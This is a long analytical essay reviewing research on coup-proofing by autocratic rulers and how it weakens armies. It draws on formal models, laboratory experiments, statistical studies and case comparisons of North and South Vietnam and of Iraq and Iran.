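The example assumes that defeat always ends the ruler's career, but Asad and Saddam both lost wars and stayed in power. If a lost war toppled the ruler only half the time, he would prefer the loyal general until the chance of war reached 81 percent. If it toppled him less than about 41 percent of the time, he would prefer the loyal general even if war were certain. Rulers who can survive defeat therefore have the most reason to weaken their armies.

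### Coups in the laboratory

Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, tested this kind of choice in laboratory experiments. Players formed groups, each with a leader who sent a general to fight a war in every round. Depending on the rules, a general could try to overthrow the leader, the group could replace its leader in an election, or the leader could not lose office.

One experiment tested whether leaders would pick a weaker general who was more likely to be loyal, such as one from the leader's own subgroup. Another tested whether leaders would rotate their generals. Fighting a war made a general stronger, even if he lost it, so a leader who kept using the same general was strengthening a rival. Leaders who faced possible coups were more likely than leaders under the other rules to choose loyalty in the first experiment and to rotate generals in the second. Elected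 leaders also made 21 poor choices, 6 of them by a single player. Without that player, elected leaders made the best choice 92 percent of the time.

The experiments isolate the threat of a coup from the other differences between dictatorships and democracies, which historical comparisons cannot do. Some of their rules made coup-proofing less attractive than it is in reality, since war came in every round and a deposed leader kept the earnings from it. Another rule made it more attractive, since a leader never lost office for losing a war. Some differences between treatments fell short of the usual 5 percent significance level. The players risked only a little money, while a deposed dictator may lose his life. The results show that people respond to the threat of a coup, but they do not measure how strongly rulers respond.

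### Can a dangerous enemy keep generals loyal?

In the example of the two generals, the competent one is equally likely to rebel whether the enemy is weak or strong. In the model of McMahon and Slantchev, a strong enemy discourages a coup. With θ for competence, m for resources, b for the benefit of loyalty and c for the cost of a coup, as before, the general stays loyal if the enemy's strength is at least

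(θm / c) × [θm / (θm + 1) − (b + c)].

With the values used earlier (θ = 1, m = 2, b = 0.3, c = 0.1), this comes to about 5.3, so any enemy stronger than that keeps him loyal. This effect could change which of the two generals the ruler prefers. If the approach of war reduced the competent general's coup risk from 15 to 5 percent, the ruler would prefer him whenever the chance of war was above 10 percent, instead of above 41 percent.

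The ruler in this model appoints the ablest general and limits his resources because competence and resources enter the same formula only as the product θm. A general who is twice as able but has half the resources has the same chance in battle and the same temptation to rebel, and he costs the ruler less.

This conclusion depends on skill and resources being interchangeable. A ruler can hardly halve an army in the middle of a war. A famous general may also be more dangerous in a coup than in battle, because units he does not command may join him. Either problem could lead the ruler to prefer a less skilled general again. Even in the model, the ruler sometimes weakens the army by giving the general fewer resources than the war requires. Muammar Qaddafi, who had taken power in a coup himself, deliberately limited the Libyan army's strength. The model and Talmadge disagree mainly about which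 part of the army a ruler who fears a coup damages.

In the model, coup-proofing can even strengthen an army. If the cost of attempting a coup rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the general in the example stays loyal against any enemy stronger than about 1.7, so the ruler can trust him with more troops. But this holds only if the precautions do no harm in battle, and McMahon and Slantchev accept that some might, such as making it hard for commanders to coordinate.

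They took their evidence from Iraq's high command in the last two years of its war with Iran, which ended in 1988. If Saddam had promoted able generals only because he needed them, he would probably have removed them when the war ended. Of 27 senior commanders, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two retired, two died, and the fate of the other four is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive.

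This is weak evidence against the idea that he feared every competent officer. Iraq invaded Kuwait only two years after the ceasefire, so he may still have expected to need good commanders. Looking only at the high command also leaves out the popular field officers who might worry a ruler most. Mali in 2012 is another awkward case. McMahon and Slantchev cite it to support their point that enemies survive a coup, since the officers who overthrew the president still had to fight the Tuareg rebels. But the rebellion did not keep these officers loyal.

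### The general who stands aside

Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds the other form of disloyalty to the theory, refusing to defend the ruler. It argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. New rulers often need a working army, so its officers may keep their careers.

Suppose a competent general has an 80 percent chance of defeating a rebellion. If he wins, he keeps a position worth 0.3 to him, and if he loses, he gets nothing, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the rebels offer him a post worth 0.27 for keeping his troops in barracks, he does better to accept. A less able general has only a 50 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.15 to him, but the rebels have little use for him and would offer a post worth only 0.05, so he fights. The numbers are invented, but they show how a dictator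 might be safer with the weaker general even if neither would ever attempt a coup.

The usual argument that a strong enemy makes a competent army necessary therefore holds only if the enemy threatens the officers as well as the ruler. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which endanger the whole elite, make a competent army loyal. In the example, if the rebels would shoot both generals, the competent one also fights, which makes him the better choice.

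Paine's theory deals with domestic uprisings and rebellions, so it applies less directly to wars between states. A foreign conqueror may disband the defeated army, which gives its officers a strong reason to fight. If the invader wants only to replace the ruler and offers to keep the officers on, they face much the same choice as in a rebellion. Quinlivan recommended that any coalition seeking to overthrow Saddam make such an offer, reasoning that a promise of survival would erode support for his regime more than a threat of destruction.

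## Statistical tests of coup-proofed armies

Case studies of coup-proofing tend to focus on armies that collapsed, such as South Vietnam's, so they cannot show how many coup-proofed armies did well. Statistical tests also include the armies that did well, but they need a measure of how thoroughly each ruler has coup-proofed his army, and most of the difficulties in this research come from that measure.

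### Counting rival forces

Most researchers measure counterbalancing, because troops are easier to count than rigged promotions. They take the size of each of a country's ground forces from the *Military Balance*, a yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and calculate an "effective number" of forces:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one force's share of all the ground troops. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament.

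| Ground forces | Effective number |
|---|---|
| One army with all the troops | 1.0 |
| Army with 95 percent, presidential guard with 5 percent | 1.1 |
| Army with 80 percent, presidential guard with 20 percent | 1.5 |
| Army with 50 percent, guard with 30 percent, interior troops with 20 percent | 2.6 |

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared how much each side in battles of that period had coup-proofed its army. According to Sudduth, they found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed. The measure has to be relative because poor coordination matters less against an enemy that is just as badly coordinated.

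This agrees with Biddle and Long's finding that attackers with more recent coups had worse exchange ratios. It is also the better test, because it does not depend on counting coups.

The effective number also has faults. It records how many forces a country has but not whether they would fight each other. A country with 450,000 soldiers and 150,000 marines, roughly the American proportions, would score 1.6 if the coders treat the marines as a separate force, even though American presidents do not keep the marines to prevent an army coup. The score also leaves out purges, rotation and informers, so Stalin's purge of his generals would not have changed it. Sudduth adds that the country experts behind the *Military Balance* define its categories differently, so some differences between countries may reflect those definitions rather than the forces themselves.

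One check on the measure is whether it predicts coups. Countries with high scores tend to be among those with the highest coup risk, which suggests that it captures something real. But in a 2012 study that Sudduth reviews, Jonathan Powell found that the effective number had no effect on coups, while a paramilitary force that was large relative to the army made coup attempts rarer and less likely to succeed. Böhmelt and Pilster later found a U-shaped pattern, with the fewest coup attempts at middling levels of counterbalancing. If the errors in the measure are random, they should make the damage coup-proofing does to armies look smaller than it is.

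The years a study covers also matter. Between 1967 and 1999, Israel fought its Arab neighbours in four wars, counting the War of Attrition and Lebanon, so any study of interstate battles in this period is likely to compare Israel with Egypt or Syria repeatedly. Those armies differed in much more than coup-proofing, and statistical controls can account only for measured differences.

### Thirteen questions about each army

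In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) wanted a measure that covered more than one coup-proofing practice. They point out that neither the United States nor Iraq had experienced a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so a count of coups scores them the same, even though the United States had a strong norm against military intervention in politics and Saddam Hussein had purged everyone who might have been able to remove him.

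Narang and Talmadge asked thirteen questions about each country that fought an interstate war over roughly the last century, and compared the answers with whether the country won or lost. States that coup-proofed, and states whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even with controls for regime type and material strength.

According to Chicago Policy Review, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as armies that did not. Armies with a significant role in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of the others. Neither political indoctrination in training nor the presence of paramilitary forces or heavily armed police had a significant effect.

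The figure for excluded officers may be based on only a few armies. Chicago Policy Review quotes Narang and Talmadge as writing that each army in this group "lost wars, and lost them in fewer than six months". If all of them lost, and three times as often as the rest, the rest lost about one war in three. At that rate, three ordinary armies would all lose by chance about 4 percent of the time, and two would both lose about 11 percent of the time, so the strength of the finding depends on how many armies the group contains. Saddam packed his officer corps with loyal men and fought Iran for eight years, so Iraq either is not in the group or does not fit that description.

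Testing thirteen questions also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5 percent level about half the time. This is less of a concern here because the results for several related questions were in the same direction.

An army's role in domestic administration is not in itself coup-proofing. Governments often have soldiers run provinces because their civil service is weak, and a state with a weak civil service will probably also struggle to supply its troops in war. The controls for material strength account for only part of this effect.

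The result for paramilitaries seems to contradict Pilster and Böhmelt's, but the two studies measured different things. Many countries have a gendarmerie that polices villages and would never fight the army, so a yes-or-no variable for paramilitaries counts some ordinary police as counterweights to the army. A second force might also increase an army's casualties in each battle without changing who wins the war. The result for indoctrination is easier to believe because it fits North Vietnam's politicised army.

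Choosing officers for loyalty may help some units. McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, argues that a ruler can give more power to officers whose ties to the regime keep them loyal, because he has less need to restrain them. He tests this on the Iraqi forces in the war with Iran, using historical evidence rather than statistics. The argument is compatible with Narang and Talmadge's result, because a ruler who gives his best tanks and most freedom to a loyal guard may get one good corps while the excluded officers' talents are wasted in the rest of the army.

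### Why small samples exaggerate

Wars between states are rare, so tests of who wins them have few cases. Suppose coup-proofed armies lose 60 percent of their wars and other armies lose 40 percent, which would be a large difference for any government planning its defence. A researcher would need about 95 armies of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 75 and 25 percent, about 15 of each would be enough.

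With 20 armies of each kind, a gap must reach about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 20 points, every significant estimate will be at least 50% too large. A threefold difference in defeats is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, unless something else in the data hides part of the damage from coup-proofing, as several things might.

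### Rulers who compensate for a weak army

A ruler who knows that coup-proofing has weakened his army can seek protection from allies or from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a 2015 study that Sudduth summarises, Cameron Brown, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon tested whether rulers do this. The study covered states around the world between 1970 and 2001 and used the effective number as its main measure of coup-proofing. Rulers who had coup-proofed their armies were more likely to seek both kinds of protection when they faced a foreign threat.

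The clearest example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared that a larger conventional army would endanger his regime and used chemical weapons against Iran to support the army he had. Such weapons suit a ruler who fears a coup because a small, trusted unit can control them, whereas an extra armoured division puts thousands more soldiers under a general's command.

Coup-proofed states can compensate for weak armies with allies or chemical weapons, which distorts any test that looks only at who won. Suppose that a normal army wins 60 percent of its wars, a coup-proofed one wins 40 percent, and a strong ally adds 20 percentage points. If only the coup-proofed state has an ally, both states win 60 percent of the time and coup-proofing seems harmless. Researchers can control for allies, but a list of wars leaves out any attacks that an enemy decided against because it feared the ally or the weapons.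 Chemical weapons can also raise the ratio of enemy losses to an army's own, making the army look more skilled than it is.

Alliances may also lead to coup-proofing, because a ruler with a powerful patron can manage with a weak army. Data on secret weapons programmes will inevitably miss some of them. If the gaps are random, they make the link harder to find, but the programmes of closed dictatorships are probably the easiest to miss.

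### Coup-proofed rulers start fewer disputes

*Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) studied whether leaders who fear a coup start international disputes to strengthen their position at home. Using worldwide data from 1962 to 2000, it found that they do, but that the tendency weakens as they build up forces to rival the army. These forces protect the leader, which reduces the need for a distraction, and they leave the army less able to fight the disputes that would provide one.

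Higher military spending made autocrats less inclined to start such disputes, but made democratic leaders at risk more inclined to. Powell attributes this difference to how the money is spent. An autocrat can hand it to soldiers as allowances, which buys their loyalty, but a democratic government has to show that it is paying for defence. Researchers who use spending per soldier as a measure of quality may therefore overrate the armies of autocrats.

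If coup-proofed rulers avoid wars, the wars they do start are unusually promising. Suppose that an ordinary army's chances of victory in the available wars are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and that coup-proofing lowers each chance by 20 percentage points, or to zero if it was below 20 percent. Suppose also that every ruler attacks only when his chance is better than even.

| | Ordinary army | Coup-proofed army |
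|---|---|---|
| Share of available wars that the ruler starts | 50% | 30% |
| Share of those wars won | 75% | 65% |
| Share won if he had to fight all the available wars | 50% | 32% |

A researcher who looked only at attackers would find a gap of 10 points, which is half the true damage. More of the damage would be visible in wars where the coup-proofed state was the target, so it helps to analyse attackers and targets separately. But targets are not a random sample either, since aggressors prefer weak victims.

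This assumes the ruler knows how much he has weakened his army. If his officers are afraid to tell him, he will also start wars he cannot win, and his record as an attacker will look worse.

### What makes a ruler coup-proof

The tests treat coup-proofing as a cause of defeat, but both could result from the ruler's expectations. Paine notes in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that in most theories, rulers prioritize coup-proofing unless they expect a strong threat from outside. A ruler who expects peace will probably also buy fewer shells and build fewer fortifications. If he is then attacked, he may lose because he was generally unprepared, and a test that doesn't account for these other preparations would overstate the effect of coup-proofing.

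Coup-proofing could equally look harmless if rulers do it because they expect peace. A ruler who judged his neighbours correctly will fight few wars, all against weak enemies, and he may win them even with a bad army.

Sudduth argues in *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* that, contrary to the common assumption, leaders become less likely to coup-proof as the risk of a coup rises, because a strong army can deter them by threatening a coup. The armies that rulers do weaken would then be those already too divided or unpopular to resist, and they might have fought badly even without coup-proofing.

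Her argument can be true even though countries with divided forces tend to have high coup risk. The effective number measures how divided an army is after decades of decisions, while her study examines when a leader takes new coup-proofing steps. A ruler may inherit three rival forces from his predecessor and not dare to create a fourth.

Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* identifies the aftermath of a failed coup as one moment when rulers dare to increase counterbalancing, since the plotters are in prison or exile and the army is in a poor position to object. Kyzym compared the change in counterbalancing in autocracies that had just had a failed coup with the change over the same years in autocracies that had not, which removes any lasting differences between the two groups. Counterbalancing rose more after failed coups, by a moderate but statistically significant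 amount.

Studying coup-proofing that follows a failed coup gives clearer evidence of cause than simply comparing countries, but the coup itself could also explain a later defeat. After a failed coup, an army loses the officers who are arrested, and those who remain distrust each other. If the country loses a war three years later, its new guard force may be only part of the reason.

### When the war has already started

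*When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) studies how the risk of a coup changes during wars between states. It uses event history modelling, which estimates how likely a coup is in each period, given what has happened up to then. Talmadge and Piplani found that the risk fell during prolonged wars, and they found no sign that war raises it. They argue that a long war removes many of the opportunities officers have to plot and carry out a coup. For example, a colonel whose regiment is at the front is too far from the capital to seize it easily.

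In the earlier example of the two generals, lowering the competent general's coup risk from 15 to 5 percent was enough to make the ruler prefer him even when war was fairly unlikely.

McMahon reached a similar conclusion from data on pairs of rival states between 1950 and 2001. Serious outside threats make officers more willing to stay loyal. He adds that rulers have a reason to provoke such threats only when they are unsure how dangerous their enemies are.

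The finding on long wars has a possible weakness. A new government may make peace after a coup, and a government at risk of a coup may settle early to avoid one. The longest wars may therefore be those fought by rulers whose officers were loyal from the start.

Civil wars seem to have the opposite effect. Bell and Sudduth's study of 1950 to 2011, as Sudduth describes it, found that coup attempts were more likely during civil wars, especially when the rebels were stronger, but were less likely to succeed. Officers who expect the government to fall may prefer a risky coup to being defeated along with it. Officers losing a foreign war could reason the same way, so a long war probably protects a ruler best while his army is holding its ground.

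A coup-proofing score from before a war may no longer describe the army that finishes it. If a ruler relaxes his controls in the third year and his troops then start to win, a test that uses the prewar score will count those victories as wins by a heavily coup-proofed army. Such cases will hide more of the damage from coup-proofing in samples with longer wars.

### Near the capital and far from it

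A single score for a country also hides differences within its army. Government troops tend to fight worse farther from the capital, where supplies are harder to deliver. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that the effect of distance depends on how intensely the ruler counterbalances.

A coup-proofed army could fight better or worse farther from the capital. If a ruler keeps his best forces around the palace, his distant troops are weaker by comparison. But the troops near the palace are also the ones he most needs to restrain, because they could reach it first. If he weakens them with frequent rotations and overlapping commands but leaves remote garrisons alone, provincial troops could fight nearly as well as those in the capital, or better. The damage from coup-proofing would then depend on where the war takes place, and a country's average effectiveness would be a poor guide to how it would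 fight a border war. Comparing one army's battles at different distances from the capital also has an advantage over comparing countries, because the army has the same government and much the same recruits in each battle.

Other tests on internal conflict are less direct. Sudduth reports that Powell found counterbalancing made civil war more likely to break out in a study of 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. This fits the idea that counterbalancing weakens armies, but rebels may also take up arms because a ruler who divides his army shuts their group out of power. By contrast, Braithwaite and Sudduth found that autocrats who coup-proofed by purging officers after a civil war were less likely to face another, perhaps because a ruler who can remove powerful generals looks too strong to challenge.

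### Comparing coup-proofing with regime type

Coup-proofing and regime type are related. Pilster and Böhmelt's *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?* (2012) treats this as a possible link between the two debates, and Sudduth cites it for the view that autocracies coup-proof more because their leaders are more exposed to coups. If so, part of democracies' record in war may be due to their having less reason to sideline their best officers. Biddle and Long's first two models are consistent with this, since the estimated benefit of democracy halved when they added schooling and coups, although schooling may account for much of the change.

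The estimated effect of coup-proofing looks larger than that of regime type. Desch's simplest regression on Reiter and Stam's data implies that a full autocracy fails to win about 59 percent of the time and a full democracy about 31 percent, a ratio of 1.9. Narang and Talmadge's ratio for armies that exclude officers is about 3. The difference between these ratios means little by itself, because the samples and definitions of defeat differ and small samples inflate statistically significant estimates.

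The results for coup-proofing are more consistent across outcomes than those for democracy. Democracies win more often, but Cochran and Long found no significant advantage for them in casualties, which makes allies, resources or careful leaders plausible explanations for their victories. Coup-proofed and coup-prone armies did worse in both casualties and victories, and the pattern appears with three different measures (recent coups, the effective number and the thirteen questions). Narang and Talmadge's result also holds when they control for regime type, so it cannot simply be a result of democracies winning more often.

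Critics have spent decades rechecking the data on democracies' wars, and the claim that democracies are more likely to win weakened considerably when Desch dropped mismatched wars and Downes added draws. The coup-proofing studies are fewer and newer, and do not seem to have faced comparable scrutiny. Checking each draw in Narang and Talmadge's data, for example, might weaken their result too.

The evidence that coup-proofing harms armies is therefore stronger than the evidence that democracy helps them, but it does not support a precise figure for the harm. Better measures of coup-proofing now exist. Sudduth has data on purges in autocracies from 1969 to 2003. Erica De Bruin records who supervises, staffs and equips each security force, and where it is deployed, which helps separate real counterweights from ordinary police. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, she points out that many earlier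 studies of counterbalancing looked only at rulers who had stayed in power, and her own research includes those who fell. A researcher could combine these data with Cochran and Long's casualty ratios, but the ratios end in 1990, so they overlap with the purge data for only about twenty years.

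## Autocratic armies that fought well and badly

Talmadge's case comparisons follow armies for years, so they can show more than tests across dozens of wars about how a single army changes under pressure, including whether it fights better after its ruler loosens his control. She compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran. All four were autocracies whose rulers interfered heavily in military affairs, yet their armies performed very differently. In South Vietnam and Iraq, some units came to fight far better than the rest.

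### Which threat the ruler fears more

Talmadge distinguishes the state from the regime, meaning the people and institutions that govern the state. A foreign invasion threatens both, but she predicts that the regime will organise the army to guard against whichever danger is most likely to remove it from power soon, which for many autocrats is a coup.

Talmadge infers a ruler's fears from two things that a researcher can judge separately from the army's practices. Nobody can observe the fears directly, and inferring them from his coup-proofing would be circular, because the fears are meant to explain the coup-proofing.

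The risk of a coup depends partly on the strength of the regime's institutions. Where one man dominates both the army and the state, a rival can overthrow the regime by arresting or killing him and perhaps a few associates. Military dictators have reason to worry because they showed other officers how to take power. A regime with a well-organised ruling party is safer, since the party can share out power and buy off opponents.

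The other is the history of relations between rulers and officers. A coup or coup attempt within living memory is the clearest warning. Other warnings include an officer corps inherited from a colonial power, a deep social divide between officers and rulers, open insubordination, and civilians who would welcome military rule. Democracies can show these signs too. Turkey had coups in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and Thailand had them in 2006 and 2014.

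A ruler who does not fear a coup still needs a reason to build a good army, because realistic training and careful selection of officers are expensive. Talmadge expects him to pay for them only if he has a dangerous enemy or wants to take territory.

| | Little foreign danger or ambition | Dangerous enemy or plans to take territory |
|---|---|---|
| Little fear of coups | Free to prepare for war, but little reason to pay for it | Practices that suit war |
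| Strong fear of coups | Practices that prevent coups | Mostly coup prevention, with exceptions if the enemy becomes the greater danger |

The exceptions in the last cell make the theory easier to test. If the theory is right, a ruler who fears both dangers will first loosen his control over the units least able to harm him, such as those far from the capital. Those units should then fight better than the rest, even though they have the same government, culture and pool of recruits.

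### Saigon's fears and Hanoi's confidence

North and South Vietnam make a good comparison because both were poor, rural and authoritarian, had emerged from French rule, and had populations of about the same size.

Ngo Dinh Diem had good reason to fear his officers. In September 1954 the chief of the general staff, General Nguyen Van Hinh, boasted that he could start a coup with one telephone call. Hinh was a French citizen whom the French had picked for the job, and he left only under American pressure. Diem survived an assassination attempt in 1957, a coup attempt in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two pilots in 1962, before a coup removed him in 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu and Nguyen Cao Ky, who led the country from 1965, had both plotted coups.

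South Vietnam also faced a dangerous foreign enemy, but the American alliance reduced the pressure to prepare for it. When South Vietnam's army did badly, the United States tended to send more help, so the government could keep the army coup-proofed without immediately suffering the consequences.

North Vietnam's ruling communist party had been building its organisation since the 1930s, and the country had no history of coups. Many leaders held senior posts in the party and the army at once. American intelligence judged in a 1959 estimate that a significant internal threat to the regime was unlikely. The regime also meant to take the South, so it had the freedom and the motive to prepare for war.

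Party membership still mattered for a soldier's career in the North, but discussions about officers repeatedly stressed military skill too. From the late 1950s, troops spent more time on military subjects and less on politics. Political officers and commanders competed for authority in the early 1960s, until the growing war settled this in the commanders' favour. After operations, units held "self-criticism sessions" where soldiers discussed what had gone wrong.

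North and South Vietnam both kept their armies under surveillance. In the North, a botched land reform set off a rural rebellion in the mid-1950s, and the regime built a police state that watched army officers as well as civilians. Talmadge argues that the North's security services were mainly looking for popular unrest, foreign influence and moderates within the party, so commanders could still speak frankly about a failed attack.

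### The division that fought differently

The best evidence for the theory is South Vietnam's 1st Division, which was responsible for the area nearest the northern border, including Hue. It was far from Saigon and of little use to anyone planning a coup.

The regime was worried there about the Struggle Movement, a series of Buddhist and student protests between 1964 and 1966. Several local commanders sided with the protesters. Saigon sent three airborne battalions under Colonel Ngo Quang Truong, who put down the movement by late 1966. Meanwhile, some 50,000 enemy fighters, including regular northern troops, had entered the area. Thieu then promoted Truong and gave him command of the division. Truong chose battalion commanders for their combat records and held regular, realistic exercises.

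In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) assesses whether each army's units can hold together in battle, carry out basic tactics, and manage complex operations in which different units and weapons have to support each other. She compares major ground battles of the Vietnam War between 1962 and 1975 in which the United States played little or no part. North Vietnamese units generally did much better than South Vietnamese ones, but the performance of South Vietnam's 1st Division was almost indistinguishable from the North's.

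At Ap Bac in January 1963, well over a thousand South Vietnamese troops with armoured carriers, artillery and American helicopters attacked about 350 guerrillas. The armoured company hesitated for hours and then attacked a few vehicles at a time. Paratroopers landed on the wrong side of the battlefield, leaving a gap through which the guerrillas escaped that night. Diem had discouraged his commanders from taking heavy casualties, partly because he wanted to preserve the troops that protected him.

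The 1st Division did much better at Hue during the Tet offensive of 1968. Communist troops overran most of the city on the first day, but Truong's headquarters held out in a corner of the old citadel with the help of the division's elite Black Panther Company. The division then fought for almost a month to retake the citadel, alongside American marines for part of that time.

North Vietnam's 1972 offensive showed that distance from Saigon was not enough to make a division fight well. The South's 3rd Division, which stood even closer to the border than the 1st, collapsed, and Quang Tri city fell at the start of May. The 3rd was only months old, which may explain much of the failure, but the comparison suggests that the 1st Division succeeded partly because of Truong. Thieu then put him in charge of the whole northern region, and his troops retook the city in September with massive American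 air support.

Truong had also proved his loyalty before he got the division. Thieu may have relied on that loyalty as much as on the division's location. Few generals would have met both conditions, though it is hard to know how many Saigon could have found.

Talmadge also considers whether nationalism explains the difference between North and South Vietnam. It clearly gave Hanoi an advantage, but she argues that it helped mainly by making the regime secure, which removed the need for coup-proofing. Nationalism also cannot explain why one southern division prepared for war while its neighbours did not.

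The second is that northern units had gained experience and organisation fighting the French. But Hanoi was in some disorder in the late 1950s, and Diem nearly destroyed its network in the South. Neither point fully rules out this explanation. Whatever its rulers feared, an army that had already beaten a European power probably had better sergeants and staff officers than one the French had built.

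### Iraq and Iran before the war

Saddam Hussein compared his army to a "pet tiger" and called it the only force capable of conspiring against him. He had reason to fear it, since his own party had come to power through a coup. He promoted some lieutenant colonels straight to major general and put them in charge of divisions they had no experience of running. In a recorded 1980 conversation, a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed a promotion only because he was not a party member. Saddam eventually let the promotion go ahead, but the commander had needed to raise it with him personally.

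Iraq's party militia, the Popular Army, gave recruits about two months of training, mostly with small arms. Its chain of command bypassed the defence ministry, and the Republican Guard reported directly to Saddam.

Iran's clerics had even less reason to trust their army. It had served the Shah, whom they had overthrown in 1979, and they learned of six coup plots in the first half of 1980. By the end of 1979 they had removed every division commander. The purges may have shrunk the officer corps by 40 percent by the eve of the war. Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, set up the Revolutionary Guard as a counterweight and stationed its men at the exits of army bases.

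Both rulers were therefore in the bottom row of the table. The one difference was that the Shah, who had also coup-proofed his officers, had trained his soldiers somewhat better with American help, and some of that skill survived the revolution.

### From Khorramshahr to Mehran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with about 2,750 tanks against 500 that Iran could use, and in places it outnumbered the defenders by as much as six to one. It expected to advance in a series of fast armoured thrusts, but many units had no clear idea what to do after crossing the border.

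At Khorramshahr, a port near the Gulf, about 3,000 Iranian regulars and several thousand Revolutionary Guards held out for four weeks with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. Iraq first sent in tanks without infantry. It then found that its infantry had no training in street fighting, and had to rush a special forces brigade and a Republican Guard brigade through a course before they could attack. Iraq suffered about 8,000 casualties and lost about 100 armoured vehicles in the battle.

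Iraqi engineers did well, however, and moved an armoured division across the Karun river at night. Talmadge suggests that Saddam allowed this skill because building bridges threatened him less than manoeuvring tanks. If so, the pattern fits deliberate political choices better than a general lack of education or money, which should have hurt the engineers too.

Iranian regulars sometimes beat larger Iraqi tank units because their crews manoeuvred and aimed better. But in January 1981 a regular armoured force attacked the same defences across mud near Abadan for three days and lost a brigade each day. Iran's leaders blamed the regulars and put more trust in the Revolutionary Guard.

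The Guard's main strength was courage. In the spring of 1982, waves of Guards and young volunteers wore down the militia units holding Iraq's lines, and regular troops drove through the gaps. Saddam had forbidden retreat, so the units on either side stayed in place while the Iranians attacked their flanks. Iran retook Khorramshahr in May and invaded Iraq that summer.

Talmadge acknowledges that these attacks are a problem for her theory. Iranian units held together far better than one would expect given their politicised leadership, probably because of religious or national feeling. She argues that their willingness to die did not make them skilled. After 1982 they repeatedly broke through Iraqi lines but had no tanks or artillery ready to exploit the gaps.

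In February 1986 Iran surprised Iraq by landing on the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Iraqi militia units panicked, and local commanders seem to have been afraid to report their losses. Leaders in Baghdad still believed the main attack would come elsewhere. Even the Republican Guard could not retake the peninsula. Saddam then seized the Iranian border town of Mehran, hoping to trade it for Faw.

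The loss of Mehran shows how Saddam's controls damaged operations. The general there wanted to occupy the hills above the town, but Saddam refused because it required elite troops he was keeping to defend Baghdad. Iran occupied the hills and attacked. When the general asked for air support, his request had to go through the capital, and approval came after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled the general and probably had him executed.

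### What Saddam changed

The two defeats shook the regime. A Hungarian diplomat reported from Baghdad in April 1986 that officers were openly blaming the president and his circle for Faw. Over the following year, Saddam expanded the Republican Guard to more than two dozen brigades, dismissed incompetent friends and relatives from its commands, and transferred outstanding officers from the rest of the army to lead it. He also took the Guard out of the front line and retrained it, from squads up to whole corps, on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Commanders could now share information and make more decisions without asking Baghdad.

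Saddam did not trust everyone, though, so he created a Special Republican Guard, drawn mostly from the original Guard, to protect him in the capital. Most of the regular army kept its old practices, although a few divisions received extra training.

The results came slowly. During Iran's offensives against Basra in early 1987, the Guard held its ground better than other units but still counterattacked poorly. In one attempt, its infantry went southwest and its tanks southeast, so neither had the other's support.

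On 17 April 1988 Iraq attacked Faw again. Guard units landed on the southern coast and joined up with regular divisions coming from the north, while artillery and aircraft responded to the ground troops' needs. Iraq retook the peninsula in 35 hours. It launched four more quick offensives by July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

| Battle | Control over the Republican Guard | Iraqi losses | Iranian losses | Result |
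|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khorramshahr, 1980 | Tight | About 8,000 casualties | About 7,000 casualties | Iraq took the city after four weeks |
| Faw, February–March 1986 | Tight | 8,000–10,000 casualties | 27,000–30,000 casualties | Iran took the peninsula and kept it |
| Basra, December 1986–April 1987 | Loosening | 8,000–15,000 killed | Up to 50,000 killed | Iraq held the city but could not regain lost ground |
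| Faw, April 1988 | Much looser | About 1,000 | Heavy, number unknown | Iraq retook the peninsula in 35 hours |

The table also shows why casualty figures need context. In the first battle for Faw, Iraq had far more artillery and aircraft and used poison gas, but it failed to retake the ground, and its own generals regarded the battle as a disaster. Its loss-exchange ratio was about 0.3, which, taken alone, would suggest that Iraq fought well.

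### How much did looser control achieve?

Iraq had several other advantages in April 1988. It attacked with about 100,000 troops against at most 15,000, used nerve gas, and faced an enemy that was running out of volunteers. Iranian soldiers who had once attacked through minefields now fled.

But Iraq had similar odds in parts of the front in 1980 and stopped within weeks. It also used far more firepower than the Iranians at Faw in 1986. Looser control best explains why Iraqi units could now work together, though it does not account for the whole victory. Kenneth Pollack, a critic of Arab armies whose work Talmadge uses, agrees that Iraqi units had never fought so well. He attributes much of the improvement to better staff planning and notes that the attacks followed rigid scripts. His account is partly compatible with hers, since staff planning could improve only if Saddam let competent officers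 do it.

Defeat can push a ruler to relax control over his army, but he still has to decide to do so. Long wars may by themselves teach armies to fight, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA 2015) argues that the length and casualties of the Iran-Iraq War forced both sides to adapt. But Iran suffered more than Iraq and did not improve in the same way. General Ali Seyyed Shirazi, a regular officer from the Shah's time, planned the successful landing at Faw in 1986, and Khomeini removed him that August in favour of the Revolutionary Guard's leaders.

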